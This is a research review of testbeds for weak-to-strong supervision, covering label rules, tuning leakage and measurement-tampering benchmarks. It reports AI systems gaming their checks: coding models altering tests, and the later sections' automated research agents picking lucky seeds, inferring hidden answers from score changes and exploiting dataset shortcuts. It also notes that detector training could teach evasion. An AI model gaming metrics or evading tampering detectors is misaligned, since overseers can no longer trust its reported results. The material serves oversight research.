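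Later results are less encouraging. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) sorted questions from six benchmarks into ten difficulty levels. Training helped significantly less as the gap between training and test levels grew, whether the training questions were easier or harder than the test questions. Hase and colleagues had already seen hints of a decline at large gaps.

The two studies also measure difficulty differently. Hase and colleagues relied mainly on human measures such as grade level, while the later study used item response theory to estimate a question's difficulty from how well models answer it. A testbed needs a human measure to decide which cases overseers could label, but a different measure may better capture how much harder the remaining cases are for the model.

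The usefulness of easy labels also depends on the training method. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) trained models on small problems and tested them on larger ones, measuring size by the number of nodes and edges in each problem's graph. Every training method except plain supervised fine-tuning improved results on the large problems, and a form of reinforcement learning did best. A testbed that allowed only plain supervised fine-tuning would have made the easy labels look useless.

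These results support allowing easy labels, but they give less reason to expect that easy labels will be enough for superhuman work. People have answered even the hard questions in these datasets, and the gap between those questions and problems no person can check may be much larger than the gap between third-grade and college questions.

### When easy labels fit two concepts

The label on an ordinary exam question has one natural meaning, that the answer is correct. Labels are less helpful when they fit a second concept equally well. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) introduces four datasets built around this problem. In *measurement tampering*, an AI makes several measurements of an outcome look good without achieving the outcome, as when a coding model alters the tests instead of fixing the program.

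In their simplest dataset, each example is a short Python program in which a vault, represented as a list, starts out containing a diamond object. A "protector" and then a "robber" run code that may change the vault. Three measurements follow: whether anything in the vault shines like a diamond, whether anything is as hard as one, and whether the vault's printed description contains the word "Diamond". The task is to say whether the diamond is still there.

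In one example, the protector adds a rock as hard as the diamond and rewrites the code that reports the shine and the contents. The robber then takes the diamond, but all three measurements still pass.

A method may learn from two sets of programs:

- The *trusted set* has 5,000 programs built from 29 simple kinds of action, none of which leads to tampering. The measurements always match the truth here, so they serve as reliable labels.
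- The *untrusted set* has 20,000 programs that also draw on 76 harder kinds of action. The method sees the measurements but not whether they are correct. All three pass in half of the programs, and in a fifth of those the diamond is missing.

Both "the diamond is there" and "all three measurements pass" fit the trusted set perfectly. They differ only in the untrusted set, where the method has no true labels. The score is the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen genuine pass above a randomly chosen fake one, so random guessing scores 0.5.

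### Why the tampering rules are as they are

Roger and colleagues based these rules on one way training might go. Developers first train an AI to imitate people. At this stage they understand its actions well enough to rule out tampering, so the trusted set comes from here. They then reward the AI for good measurements, and its actions may become too complicated to follow, which makes the data from this stage untrusted. Some tampering in the untrusted set is tolerable, because detection is meant to help developers learn from those failures and make them rarer.

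The task is difficult because the trusted set contains no labeled tampering. Roger and colleagues give two reasons for this restriction. First, labeling a program as tampered requires a further check, such as a person reading the code, and they want methods that work even when the AI can fool that check too. Second, people may be unable to construct an example that fools every measurement and still understand it well enough to know the truth.

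These are good reasons to exclude examples of complete tampering. Roger and colleagues acknowledge that the reasons apply less to examples where only some measurements are false, which they excluded mostly for simplicity. They suggest that developers using these methods in practice could write such examples by hand, so this part of the rule is probably stricter than the limits developers will face in deployment.

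They also chose to fine-tune models instead of asking a large language model whether the diamond is there. Asking would work on at least some of the datasets, and in one of them GPT-4's answers are the ground truth. But when a situation is beyond human understanding, the model's answer might reflect what people would believe, since no training text contains superhuman answers to such questions.

The testbed has two ceilings. Roger and colleagues got the first by fine-tuning the whole model on the true labels. Fine-tuning may teach the model things it did not know, which would make this ceiling too high. They got the second by leaving the model unchanged and training only a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal features. The probe misses any knowledge that a simple classifier can't read, which makes this ceiling too low. They could not say which ceiling was more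 realistic, so they reported both.

### Results on the tampering datasets

| Dataset | Is this true? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | The diamond is still there | Four techniques beat the simple baselines |
| Generated stories | An AI in a story will really meet its profit target | One technique does best, well below the ceiling; simple baselines fail |
| Text properties | A text meets a stated condition | The same technique beats the baselines, well below the ceiling |
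| Function correctness | A program that may pass its tests is correct | Nothing beats the baselines |

The technique that did best on the stories and texts looks for evidence of tampering. When an AI tries to tamper with three measurements and succeeds with only two, the measurements disagree. The technique trains a probe to recognize these failed attempts, then uses it to look for signs of tampering in cases where every measurement passes. It therefore depends on the rule that lets methods see the measurements in the untrusted set.

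It also depends on disagreement being a sign of tampering. In the function dataset, an honest mistake can make a program pass some tests and fail others. Roger and colleagues consider the function and text datasets less realistic for this reason, though they were unsure whether the poor results came from flaws in the datasets or in the techniques.

*ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) used the diamonds and stories again, with a stricter label rule. Its method, ACE, ignores the untrusted measurements. It trains two classifiers to fit the trusted labels but disagree confidently on a small share of the untrusted cases. The hope is that one learns the truth and the other the measurements. ACE came within 0.01 of the best technique on the diamonds. On the stories, it easily beat the simple baselines but not the best technique.

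Access to the untrusted measurements therefore helped very little on the diamonds. That is encouraging for the case Daniels and colleagues have in mind, in which an AI is skilled enough never to leave a failed attempt behind. ACE does need a guess at how often the two concepts differ, and the guess of at least 10 percent was close to the true rate.

Daniels and colleagues also reran the evidence-of-tampering technique. It scored 0.985 on the diamonds and 0.961 on the stories, compared with the 0.95 and 0.86 they cite from the original work. They suspect the gap comes from random differences in the starting weights and the order of the data, and they warn against comparing scores across the two papers. If chance can move a score by 0.1, small differences between methods on these datasets are weak evidence that one method is better.

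Other work with trusted data has also had mixed results. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) trained detectors to flag test cases whose internal features differed from those seen in training. The detectors did well on some tasks, but none worked across all models and tasks.

In a later post, *Measurement tampering detection as a special case of weak-to-strong generalization*, the Redwood Research team behind the benchmark explained why they expect tampering to be the easier problem. A weak supervisor makes all kinds of honest mistakes. The tampering setup assumes that the measurements would be sufficient if nobody interfered with them, so tampering is the only kind of error to find. That assumption may be reasonable for an AI running a power plant, where overseers can measure whether electricity comes out. Roger and colleagues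 concede that it may fail for alignment research, where people may not be able to judge an idea until the whole problem is solved.

A different objection, from a reply to the post, is that training an AI against a tampering detector also teaches it to avoid detection, and that a clever enough AI will end up evading the detector instead of behaving well. The benchmark can't settle this because its datasets are fixed and don't adapt to the detector.

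### No labels at all

In *unsupervised elicitation*, the method gets no external labels. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, had a model label its own training data by searching for the set of labels that fits together best. They score a set of labels as follows:

score = α × (sum of log probabilities) − (number of contradictions)

To get the log probabilities, they hide each label in turn, show the model all the others, and record the probability it assigns to the hidden one. The total is high when all the labels seem to express one idea, such as "this solution is mathematically correct". The labels would also be very predictable if every solution were marked "true", so the second term penalizes contradictions, such as marking two different answers to one problem true. The weight α sets the balance between the terms.

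The search starts from almost nothing:

1. Give random labels to a few examples, typically eight.
2. Pick an example and give it the label the model finds most likely in light of the others.
3. Resolve contradictions by trying the consistent options for a clashing pair and taking the one with the best score.
4. Keep the change if the total score rises. If it falls, sometimes keep the change anyway, but less often when the fall is large or the search is far along.

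After many repetitions, the researchers fine-tune the model on the labels it has found. With Llama 3 models, this matched training on true labels for judging math solutions and common misconceptions. It also beat training on human labels for judging which of two chatbot replies was more helpful and harmless. Each of those human labels came from one annotator, while each test answer was the majority vote of four people, so the human baseline was trained on noisier labels than the ones used to test it.

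The result that best fits the no-labels rule comes from a task people do badly, guessing which of two blog posts a man wrote. The method reached 80 percent accuracy, the same as training on true labels. Five human annotators reached 60 percent on the test examples. Only 53.8 percent of their training labels were right, so close to the 50 percent expected from guessing that the labels are of little use.

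Wen and colleagues also used the method in training a chat assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant scored about as well as a version trained with Anthropic's production-grade human labels, with higher scores on chat and safety and lower scores on math and coding. The scores came from another reward model, so they don't show that the two assistants' answers were equally correct.

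The researchers then designed a task the method could not do. They imagined someone who loves poems about the sun, and built pairs of poems in which the preferred one always contained the word "sun". They told the model only to judge which poem was better. It did no better than guessing, because its concept of a good poem had nothing to do with the sun.

The failure is unsurprising, but it shows a limit of the rule. A method without labels can find only concepts that are already *salient* to the model, meaning ones the model readily picks up without guidance. Developers can still steer the method through the task description, the choice of examples and the consistency checks, but it cannot learn a preference that none of these conveys. The Redwood post raises a more dangerous possibility. In a model trained on human writing, "what people think" may be more salient than "what is true", and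 it can be just as consistent. Later stress tests of label-free methods examine this problem.

### Paying for labels

A fixed budget lets the developer decide how to divide the money. Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, priced a correct label at $1 and a weak one at $0.10, in a made-up currency. The weak labels came from the small model Qwen-1.5 0.5B. The larger Llama 3 8B trained first on weak labels and then on correct ones, and the researchers varied how much of each to buy. Averaged over five yes-or-no tasks, the best choices were:

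| Budget | Best use of the money |
|---|---|
| $64 or less | Weak labels only |
| $256 to $512 | A mixture |
| $1,024 or more | Correct labels only |

A very small budget buys only a few dozen correct labels, which are too few to teach the model the task, while several hundred weak labels can at least teach it roughly what to do. With a larger budget, extra weak labels stop helping, and additional money is better spent on correct ones. Once a developer can afford enough correct labels, the weak ones add nothing.

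A budget of $257 buys 257 correct labels or 2,570 weak ones. Averaged over three of the tasks, the best mixture at this budget had about 90 percent weak labels and reached 77 percent accuracy. That is roughly 1,220 weak labels for $122 and 135 correct ones for $135, so about half the money goes to each. In the same average, including a minority of weak labels still helped slightly at $1,025.

How the researchers used the correct labels also mattered a little. At $257, buying labels for the examples the model was least certain about raised accuracy from 77 to 79 percent, though that is within the margin of error. The confidence term from the original weak-to-strong work did not help. At $65, adding two labeled examples to each prompt raised accuracy from 70 to 75 percent, and it hardly mattered whether their labels were correct.

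The $0.10 price leaves out the cost of the 8,000 true labels used to train the small model. At the same rates, those labels would cost $8,000, nearly twice the largest budget in the accuracy comparison. Leaving out this cost is fair if the small model stands in for a person who already has some grasp of the task. But a developer who had to train a small labeler from scratch would do better to train the large model directly on those 8,000 labels.

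Larger models need fewer labels. On MMLU exam questions, 256 correct labels did not reliably elicit Llama 3 8B's knowledge, but they elicited most of the 70-billion-parameter version's knowledge. GPT-4o-mini reached 92 percent with about ten labels, the fewest that OpenAI's fine-tuning service accepts. That service may have helped in ways the researchers could not see, and MMLU knowledge may be unusually easy to elicit from a model that has already had chat training. Still, the trend suggests that small numbers of good labels will become more valuable as models improve.

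### If developers can afford a few hundred expert labels

A developer might be able to pay experts to label 300 hard cases correctly. A testbed that bans all labels would then favor methods that guess which concept the developers want, and exclude methods that use a few labels well. In the sun example, the label-free method fails completely, but a few dozen labeled pairs would make the pattern easy to detect.

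Even where label-free methods succeed, they may offer little advantage if labels are available. In Wen and colleagues' comparison of prompting methods on the chatbot-reply task, the version with true labels used 160 examples, as many as fit in the prompt. Matching that result without labels is impressive, but a developer who can collect 160 labels gains little from it.

A few labels are especially useful for choosing between concepts that fit the same data. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022), an earlier method in the same family as ACE, comes with a formula for how many labels are enough to pick the best of several classifiers:

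m = 2(ln 2N − ln δ) / Δ²

Here N is the number of classifiers, δ is the acceptable chance of picking the wrong one, and Δ is the difference in error rate between the best and the second best. In the diamond task, a classifier that has learned the truth and one that has learned the measurements differ on the 10 percent of untrusted programs that are fake passes, so Δ is 0.1. For a 5 percent chance of error, the formula gives about 880 randomly chosen labels. If experts label only programs on which the two classifiers disagree, one classifier is always right and the other always wrong, so Δ is 1 and nine labels are enough. Real classifiers differ less cleanly and would need more labels, but a few hundred well-chosen ones should often be enough to identify the best one.

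All of this assumes that the experts are right about the hard cases. Roger and colleagues banned labeled examples of tampering because they feared an AI that could fool the experts as well. Nine expert labels on the disputed programs could then strongly favor the wrong classifier, because those are the programs where the AI has made things look good. A ban is also reasonable where human labels are nearly worthless, as in the blog task.

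The no-labels rule is a good model of tasks that nobody can be trusted to judge. It is a poor model of tasks where good judgment is available but expensive, and much near-term work, such as checking code for security flaws, seems closer to this kind. For such tasks, a testbed should report each method's score with no expert labels, ten, a hundred and several hundred, counting any labels used for tuning. A developer could then see how many labels ordinary fine-tuning needs to match a label-free method, and work out what experts would charge for them.

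## Who may look at the true answers while a method is being chosen

Labels used for tuning are easy to overlook. A method can train without any true answers and still score higher because of them, since researchers often use the hidden answers to check the decisions they make around a training run. They may keep the version of the model that scored best during training, a practice called *early stopping*. They may try twenty settings of the *hyperparameters*, such as the learning rate, and keep the best. They may repeat a run with different random seeds, which control things like the order of the examples, and keep the luckiest run. A team that tries a dozen ideas will usually write up the one that scored highest.

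Some of the benefit is luck. Suppose a model is right 75 percent of the time and the test has 1,000 questions. Chance alone typically moves its score by about 1.4 percentage points in either direction. If researchers score many equally good runs and keep the one with the highest score, they will tend to keep a lucky one. The table shows how much this overstates accuracy and the performance gap recovered (PGR) on average, assuming that chance affects each run independently and that the ceiling is ten points above the weak supervisor.

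| Runs scored | Accuracy overstated by (points) | PGR overstated by |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.1 | 0.21 |
| 100 | 3.4 | 0.34 |
| 1,000 | 4.4 | 0.44 |

Runs of the same method share many mistakes, so the real error is smaller. But much of that error comes from the first few runs, so cutting the number of runs from 1,000 to 10 removes only about half of it.

The rest of the benefit is real, so it is harder to detect. The version that scores best on the hidden answers is often a better model, and would also do better on fresh questions. Testing on fresh questions therefore reveals luck but not this kind of help. Developers supervising a superhuman system could not have found that version, because they would have no answers to check it against.

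### Stopping at the right moment

Early stopping matters a great deal in weak-to-strong training because a student trained on weak labels tends to learn the task first and its supervisor's mistakes later. With unlimited data, the student should end up imitating its supervisor perfectly, which would give a PGR of zero. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, Burns and colleagues often saw accuracy rise and then fall within the first pass through the training data.

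Developers can decide when to stop training without using the true answers by setting aside some weakly labeled examples and stopping when the student agrees most with their weak labels. Burns and colleagues did this on the language tasks, and used no early stopping on chess or reward modeling. They also measured how much a "cheating" version would gain by using the true answers to choose the best stopping point.

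| Setting | Compared with | Gain in PGR from stopping by true answers |
|---|---|---|
| Language tasks | End of training | 15 points |
| Language tasks | Stopping by weak labels | 10 points |
| Reward modeling | End of training | 5 points |
| Language tasks, large gap, plain fine-tuning | Stopping by weak labels | 15 points |
| Language tasks, large gap, confidence loss | Stopping by weak labels | 5 points |

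Plain fine-tuning recovered only about 10 percent of the gap on reward modeling, so even a small gain there is large in proportion. When the team used the true answers to decide when to stop training, and added a training stage that used no preference labels, they recovered 30 to 40 percent of the gap, which they considered competitive with the other two settings. A testbed that allowed this kind of stopping would have hidden how poorly weak supervision works on reward modeling, the task closest to how developers align chatbots today.

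### How the leak shrinks the confidence loss's lead

The confidence loss is the extra training term that raised PGR so much in the original experiments. It mixes two goals:

loss = (1 − α) × CE(student, weak label) + α × CE(student, student's own rounded answer)

CE is cross-entropy, which is low when the student gives a high probability to the target. The rounded answer is the student's current prediction turned into a yes or no. The weight α starts at 0 and rises over the first fifth of training to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others.

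The formula is equivalent to training on a blended label. Suppose the weak supervisor assigns a 30 percent chance that an answer is correct, while the student assigns 90 percent, which rounds to 1. With α at 0.75, the blended label is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1, or 0.825. The student therefore stays fairly close to its own prediction instead of being pulled down toward 0.3. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR on language tasks from about 25 percent to nearly 80 percent.

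The confidence loss and early stopping partly solve the same problem, since both keep the student from learning its supervisor's mistakes. Using true answers to decide when to stop therefore helps plain fine-tuning more. When the gap between the models is large, it adds about 15 points to plain fine-tuning and 5 to the confidence loss. Plain fine-tuning would rise from 25 percent to roughly 40, and the confidence loss from 80 percent to roughly 85, reducing the confidence loss's lead from 55 points to about 45. The estimate is rough because the 25 and 80 come from the most extreme pair of models and the 15 and 5 from large gaps in general.

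A lead of 55 points would remain despite that, but a lead of less than ten might not. On two of their three tasks, Lang and colleagues gained six to eight points by choosing labels selectively. In general, looking at the answers helps most with methods that go wrong late in training, so a testbed that allows it will undervalue methods that avoid this problem on their own.

The confidence loss also leaks a little information about the true labels. To round the student's predictions, Burns and colleagues set the cutoff so that exactly half of each batch counts as yes. Half is a good guess because the experimenters used the true labels to balance the datasets between yes and no answers. Setting the cutoff this way made little difference in most cases but a significant one in a few. For unbalanced data, the team suggests estimating the share of yes answers from the weak supervisor's predictions,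 which a developer could do.

### Holding out a model and half the tasks

Burns and colleagues acknowledge that they checked their methods against the true answers many times while developing them. To partly address this, they held out GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks throughout the project. They tuned hyperparameters only on smaller models and on 8 of the 22 language datasets. Settings that suited only those 8 datasets would have done poorly on the rest.

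Developers could do the same in deployment by settling every detail of a method on tasks with known answers before applying it to a task nobody can check. This is only a partial remedy because the held-out tasks closely resembled the others. All were yes-or-no questions with balanced answers.

It also did not cover the choice between methods. The confidence loss did best on language tasks, the extra stage of training did best on reward modeling, and *bootstrapping* did best on chess. In bootstrapping, a small model supervises a slightly larger one, which supervises a larger one still. It gave only small gains on language tasks and none on reward modeling. A developer facing a fourth kind of task would not know which of the three to use, so reporting the best method for each setting relies on a choice that could only be made with the true answers.

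The paper also lists about a dozen ideas that gave little or no consistent improvement. It states that not all of them were tuned optimally, so some might have done better with more tuning.

EleutherAI's rerun used weak labels to decide when to stop training, as Burns and colleagues had done on the language tasks. The confidence loss beat plain fine-tuning on 16 of 21 datasets, but two statistical tests gave p-values of 0.135 and 0.079, so the evidence for a typical benefit is weak. This does not contradict the original result, because EleutherAI's models were in a size range where Burns and colleagues had also seen little effect. EleutherAI concluded that results vary so much between tasks that developers will need a more reliable way to check them than naive human supervision.

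### Semi-supervised learning: more labels for tuning than for training

Researchers met this problem years earlier in semi-supervised learning, where a model trains on a few labeled examples and many unlabeled ones. To test a method, they usually take a fully labeled set of images and remove most of the labels. Oliver, Odena and colleagues (2018), in *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms*, pointed out that researchers removed labels only from the training images and kept them on the images used for tuning. On SVHN, a set of pictures of digits, many papers trained on 1,000 labels and tuned on about 7,000 others, although anyone who had those 7,000 labels in practice would train on them.

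Oliver and colleagues tuned every semi-supervised method for 1,000 rounds, and did the same for a baseline that ignored the unlabeled images. The advantage of semi-supervised learning over the baseline shrank. An earlier paper had reported that one method cut the error rate on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, from 34.85 to 12.36 percent. In the new comparison, the same method cut it from 20.26 to 16.37 percent. The underlying network had also changed, so better tuning of the baseline explains only part of the difference.

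The researchers then tried smaller *validation sets*, meaning the labeled examples used for tuning. On SVHN, the methods' error rates on the test images ran from 5.35 to 7.62 percent. With 1,000 validation images, as many as the training set had, the researchers could tell some of the methods apart. With 100, which they considered a realistic number, they could not tell any apart. Comparing all the methods on the same 100 images, which removes some of the noise, still did not let them rank the methods.

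A standard bound implies that researchers need nearly 20,000 labeled examples to be 95 percent sure that a measured error rate is within one point of the true rate. The best methods often differed by less than a point.

Later, *DMT* (2020) tuned its method for CIFAR-10 on 200 images, where most earlier work had used 5,000. To learn more from each image, it measured the probability that the model gave to the correct class instead of scoring the answer as right or wrong. *Systematic comparison of semi-supervised and self-supervised learning for medical image classification* (2023) found that tuning on a validation set of realistic size worked and was often necessary on a new task. Oliver and colleagues had warned that such tuning might be "somewhat futile", which now looks too pessimistic for at least some tasks, but their argument for counting the labels still holds.

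### Domain generalization: choosing settings for unseen data

In domain generalization, a model trains on several kinds of data, such as photographs and sketches, and must then handle a kind it has never seen, such as cartoons. Researchers have no cartoons to tune on, so they must guess which settings will carry over. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) found that in many papers, researchers did not explain how they chose their settings, so they may have used the test data.

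To compare selection rules, they built a testbed called DomainBed with nine algorithms and seven datasets. They ran each algorithm with 20 random settings and used each rule to choose one of them. They repeated the study three times, training 45,900 networks. The table shows average accuracy for four of the algorithms.

| Algorithm | Settings chosen on held-back data from the training domains | Settings chosen by leaving out one training domain at a time | Settings chosen on the test domain |
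|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training on all the data | 67.0 | 63.8 | 68.9 |
| IRM | 66.0 | 62.9 | 69.2 |
| CORAL | 67.2 | 63.9 | 69.1 |
| MMD | 66.8 | 64.7 | 69.4 |

IRM (invariant risk minimization) tries to learn features for which the same classifier works best in every domain. CORAL and MMD push the features from different domains to have similar statistics. IRM ranked eighth of the nine algorithms with settings chosen on the training domains, but second with settings chosen on the test domain. Ordinary training fell from third to sixth. The differences are small, and no algorithm beat ordinary training by more than a point under any rule for choosing settings.

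IRM's rise came from one dataset, Colored MNIST, in which the link between a digit's color and its label changes from domain to domain. Its accuracy there went from 51.8 to 70.2 percent when the researchers could choose settings on the test domain. This is probably because color is a useful clue in the training domains, so a model that ignores it scores worse there and is rejected when settings are chosen on those domains. On the other six datasets taken together, IRM trailed ordinary training under both rules.

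Alignment testbeds with trusted data have a similar problem. In the diamond task, the truth and the measurements always agree on the trusted examples, so tuning on those examples cannot favor the truth over the measurements. It may even favor the measurements if they are slightly easier to learn.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz concluded that the selection rule is part of the method. They recommended that anyone who proposes an algorithm also explain how to choose its settings, and that anyone who uses the test domain to choose them disclose this and limit their access to it. They allowed each algorithm 20 evaluations on the test domain, one per setting, and judged only the final version of each model, which ruled out early stopping. As an alternative to a cap, they suggested adding random noise to each score before reporting it, a technique from data privacy. Some later work separates results for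 settings chosen on the training domains from results for settings chosen on the test domain. *SAND-mask* (2021), for example, reports them in separate tables.

### Few-shot learning: how a leading method lost its lead

In few-shot learning, a language model learns a task from a handful of examples. Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021), in *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, noticed that researchers often chose the prompts and settings using many more labeled examples. They tested what happens when researchers choose them using only the handful. One approach, cross-validation, holds out each example in turn and checks how well the model predicts it from the others.

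Prompts for factual questions that were chosen using only five examples scored 5 to 7 points below the best prompt. They closed only 20 to 40 percent of the gap between an average prompt and the best one. Using up to 40 examples did not clearly help.

Perez and colleagues also examined ADAPET, then the leading few-shot method on SuperGLUE, a standard set of language tasks. Its published average was 77.3, ahead of two earlier methods, iPET at 76.8 and PET at 74.1. When they chose two of ADAPET's settings using only the 32 training examples, its average dropped to between 73.0 and 73.4, below both earlier methods. Choosing the settings at random would have given 73.9.

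The new ranking is not quite fair either, because it uses the published iPET and PET scores, and Perez and colleagues doubted that such elaborate methods had been designed without validation examples. The result shows that ADAPET's lead depended on extra labels, but not which method is best without them.

They advised researchers to count every example that influenced any decision, and to report every setting tried and the number of test evaluations, ideally one. They also warned against reusing settings that earlier papers had tuned on the same benchmark, since those settings carry information about its answers.

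Claims to use no labels need the same scrutiny. Perez and colleagues point out that OpenAI's image model CLIP was known for classifying images without task-specific training examples. But its developers had tuned its prompts and label names on ImageNet's 1.28 million labeled training images, and they reported a 5 percent gain from tuning the prompts. A label-free alignment method could gain in the same way if its designers revised the task description after seeing the scores.

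### Agents that could ask for a score at any time

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, an April 2026 Anthropic study by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, took repeated scoring much further. Nine AI agents running Claude Opus 4.6 worked on the weak-to-strong problem. They proposed ideas, wrote code, trained models and shared their findings on a forum. The weak supervisor was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base, both small enough that a training run takes under two hours.

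The researchers prepared three tasks, each with a second set of test questions that differed from the training data.

| Task | Training and first test set | Second test set |
|---|---|---|
| Predict which chat reply people prefer | HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 | RM-Bench and RewardBench 2 |
| Judge whether a math answer is right | DAPO-Math-17K | AIME 2024 and 2025 |
| Judge whether a program is right | Easy to medium problems from TACO | Medium-hard to very hard problems from TACO |

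For a human baseline, two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods. The best reached a PGR of 0.23 on the chat task. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, using 800 hours of agent time and about $18,000.

The agents' search was larger as well as better. Two people working eight hours a day for seven days put in 112 hours. The variety of the search also mattered. When the researchers did not start the agents in different directions, all nine soon settled on similar ideas, and they reached almost three times the human baseline, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a shorter account of the study. A wider search finds more good ideas, but it also makes a high score by chance more likely, and we cannot tell from the score on the chat task whether good ideas or luck produced it.

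Wen, Qiu and colleagues removed all true labels from the agents' workspaces. An agent sent its predictions to a server, which returned the PGR, and it could do this as often as it liked. The researchers concede that this made the test set "essentially" a validation set. The agents found several ways to exploit it:

- They trained with many random seeds, kept the model that scored best, and used it to train the next generation of models.
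- They worked out some of the hidden answers from changes in the score.
- On the math task, they noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right.
- On the coding task, they grouped programs by the model that had written them and learned which groups were more often correct. They also ran the programs against tests of their own.

The shortcuts on math and coding solved the tasks without using the supervisor's labels or the student's knowledge, so they didn't address the problem the testbed was meant to study. The researchers had expected none of these shortcuts, and the agents found a new one each time the researchers patched the environment. The researchers therefore ran the main search only on the chat task, which resisted shortcuts best. But picking seeds and learning from the score don't depend on a flaw in the questions, so a better dataset does little to prevent them.

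Anthropic reports that it detected and disqualified the entries that cheated, but that only deals with the cases someone recognized. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the UK's AI Security Institute, argues that strong optimization concentrates the remaining errors where human reviewers are least likely to notice them. The paper cites this kind of work as an early stage of automated research, in which people still have to judge whether agents have improved the metric or the property it is supposed to measure.

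### Why a cap on scoring requests did not help

Wen, Qiu and colleagues found that limiting how often agents could ask for a score suppressed the cheating only when the limit was extreme, around ten submissions over hundreds of hours of work. At any limit that still let the agents do research, they budgeted their requests more carefully and went back to the same tricks.

DomainBed allowed at most 20 looks at the test data, but the experimenters drew the settings at random in advance, so each look revealed only the quality of one setting. An agent decides what to submit after seeing the earlier scores, and can save its requests for the most informative submissions. Even for a researcher who only picks seeds, the first ten looks do about half as much damage as a thousand.

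Adding noise to the scores, as Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suggested, would make each score less informative. It would also slow honest experiments, since researchers would need to request more scores to detect a real improvement. It would be better to let agents request as many scores as they like on some tasks and to judge the results on others, as Wen, Qiu and colleagues also recommend. The follow-up study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), tested its best methods on a held-out benchmark and in open-ended audits.

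### Whether the agents' methods carried over

The researchers applied two of the agents' best ideas from the chat task to math and coding. The top method recovered 0.94 of the gap on math and 0.47 on coding, which was still twice the human baseline. The other recovered 0.75 on math but made results worse on coding, where the student's untrained predictions, which it depended on, were poor.

These figures are better evidence than the 0.97, because the agents had developed both ideas on a different task. The test was still not entirely strict, because the researchers kept the methods fixed but allowed hyperparameter tuning on the new datasets. Any tuning against the true scores would have brought back some of the leak.

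They also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It estimates how often the supervisor is wrong on different kinds of examples, combines those estimates with the strong model's initial predictions, and trains on the corrected labels. On data about which chat replies are more helpful, the best configuration improved the score by 0.5 points, which is within the noise.

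The researchers think the problem was the model's initial preferences, which were too weak to correct many labels. They had asked the model to choose between two replies with a single token, A or B. They suspect that they failed to draw out what the model knew, and mention that they did not try letting it reason before answering.

This explanation fits how the method works. If the model barely favors either answer, the corrected labels stay close to the supervisor's, and the method becomes similar to ordinary training. The explanation also fits the failure on coding, where the student's own predictions were again the weak point. But the researchers proposed it after seeing the result and have not tested it.

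Alternatively, the method may have won on the chat task because repeated scoring had fitted it to one dataset and one pair of models. The two explanations overlap, because a search guided by true answers will favor methods that need clear initial leanings if the model in the experiment happens to have them. The researchers similarly say that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the data and models they were developed on.

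Letting Sonnet 4 reason before choosing could help decide between the explanations. If the method then works, the researchers' explanation is probably right. Running one of the older, human-tuned methods through the same production system would also help. If that method also brings no improvement, the difficulty lies in the production setting, not in how the agents found their idea.

The trial has little bearing on the agents' top result. Anthropic says it tried the agents' most effective method in production, but according to the full study, that method had a PGR of 0.78 on the chat task. Nobody has reported a production test of the method that scored 0.97.

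### A selection rule that developers could follow

Developers will lack true answers on the tasks that matter most but have plenty of them elsewhere. A testbed can copy this by splitting its tasks into two groups. Researchers would tune freely on one group, then fix everything, including the stopping rule, the settings and the number of seeds, and submit once on the other group, which they had never scored. New questions from the same task are not enough, because the agents' shortcuts on math and coding also worked on the second test sets.

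Banning all tuning would be too strict, since it would favor methods that work with their default settings. Some developers will also have a few hundred expert labels on the hard task itself, and a testbed that assumes they do should let them use those labels to choose between methods. By the bound that Oliver and colleagues used, 300 labels are enough to measure accuracy to within about eight points. That is too imprecise to rank two methods that differ by two points, but it is enough to detect a method that has learned the wrong thing entirely.

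Results chosen with the true answers are still worth reporting in a separate column, because they show how much a better selection rule could gain. For plain fine-tuning across a large gap, the possible gain was about 15 points of PGR, so a good way to decide when to stop training would be valuable. With the confidence loss it was about 5 points, so researchers' time is probably better spent on something else.

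## What a method may know about the cases it will be judged on

A testbed can hide every answer and still give a method useful information about the test. If researchers balance a dataset so that half its statements are true, a method can reject any labeling that marks 90 percent of them true. If every question comes from a math exam, a method never has to recognize a question with no answer. Many methods depend on such facts, but researchers seldom state them as rules because they are properties of the data.

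These facts concern the *target distribution*, the kind and mix of cases on which a method will be used and judged. Developers would know only some of these facts in deployment.

| What a method may know | Would a developer know it? |
|---|---|
| Unlabeled examples of the cases | Usually, except for cases that have not come up yet |
| The proportion of true and false cases | Rarely. A developer may know that attacks are rare, but not how rare |
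| Which misleading features the data contain | Partly. Some biases of language models are well known, and others are undiscovered |
| Whether every question has an answer | Partly. A person can recognize a question about political values, but may not notice that a research question is beyond the model |

Allowing unlabeled examples is the easiest of these to justify, but the examples can contain help that would be unavailable in deployment. For reward modeling, Burns and colleagues added a training stage on the text of chatbot replies, which raised PGR by 10 to 20 percent. The text included replies that raters had ranked worst, so it should not have revealed which ones people preferred. But people or stronger models may have written some of the replies, and a developer supervising the strongest model would have no stronger model to learn from. Burns and colleagues suggest collecting replies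 only from weaker models.

### Taking away the other three advantages

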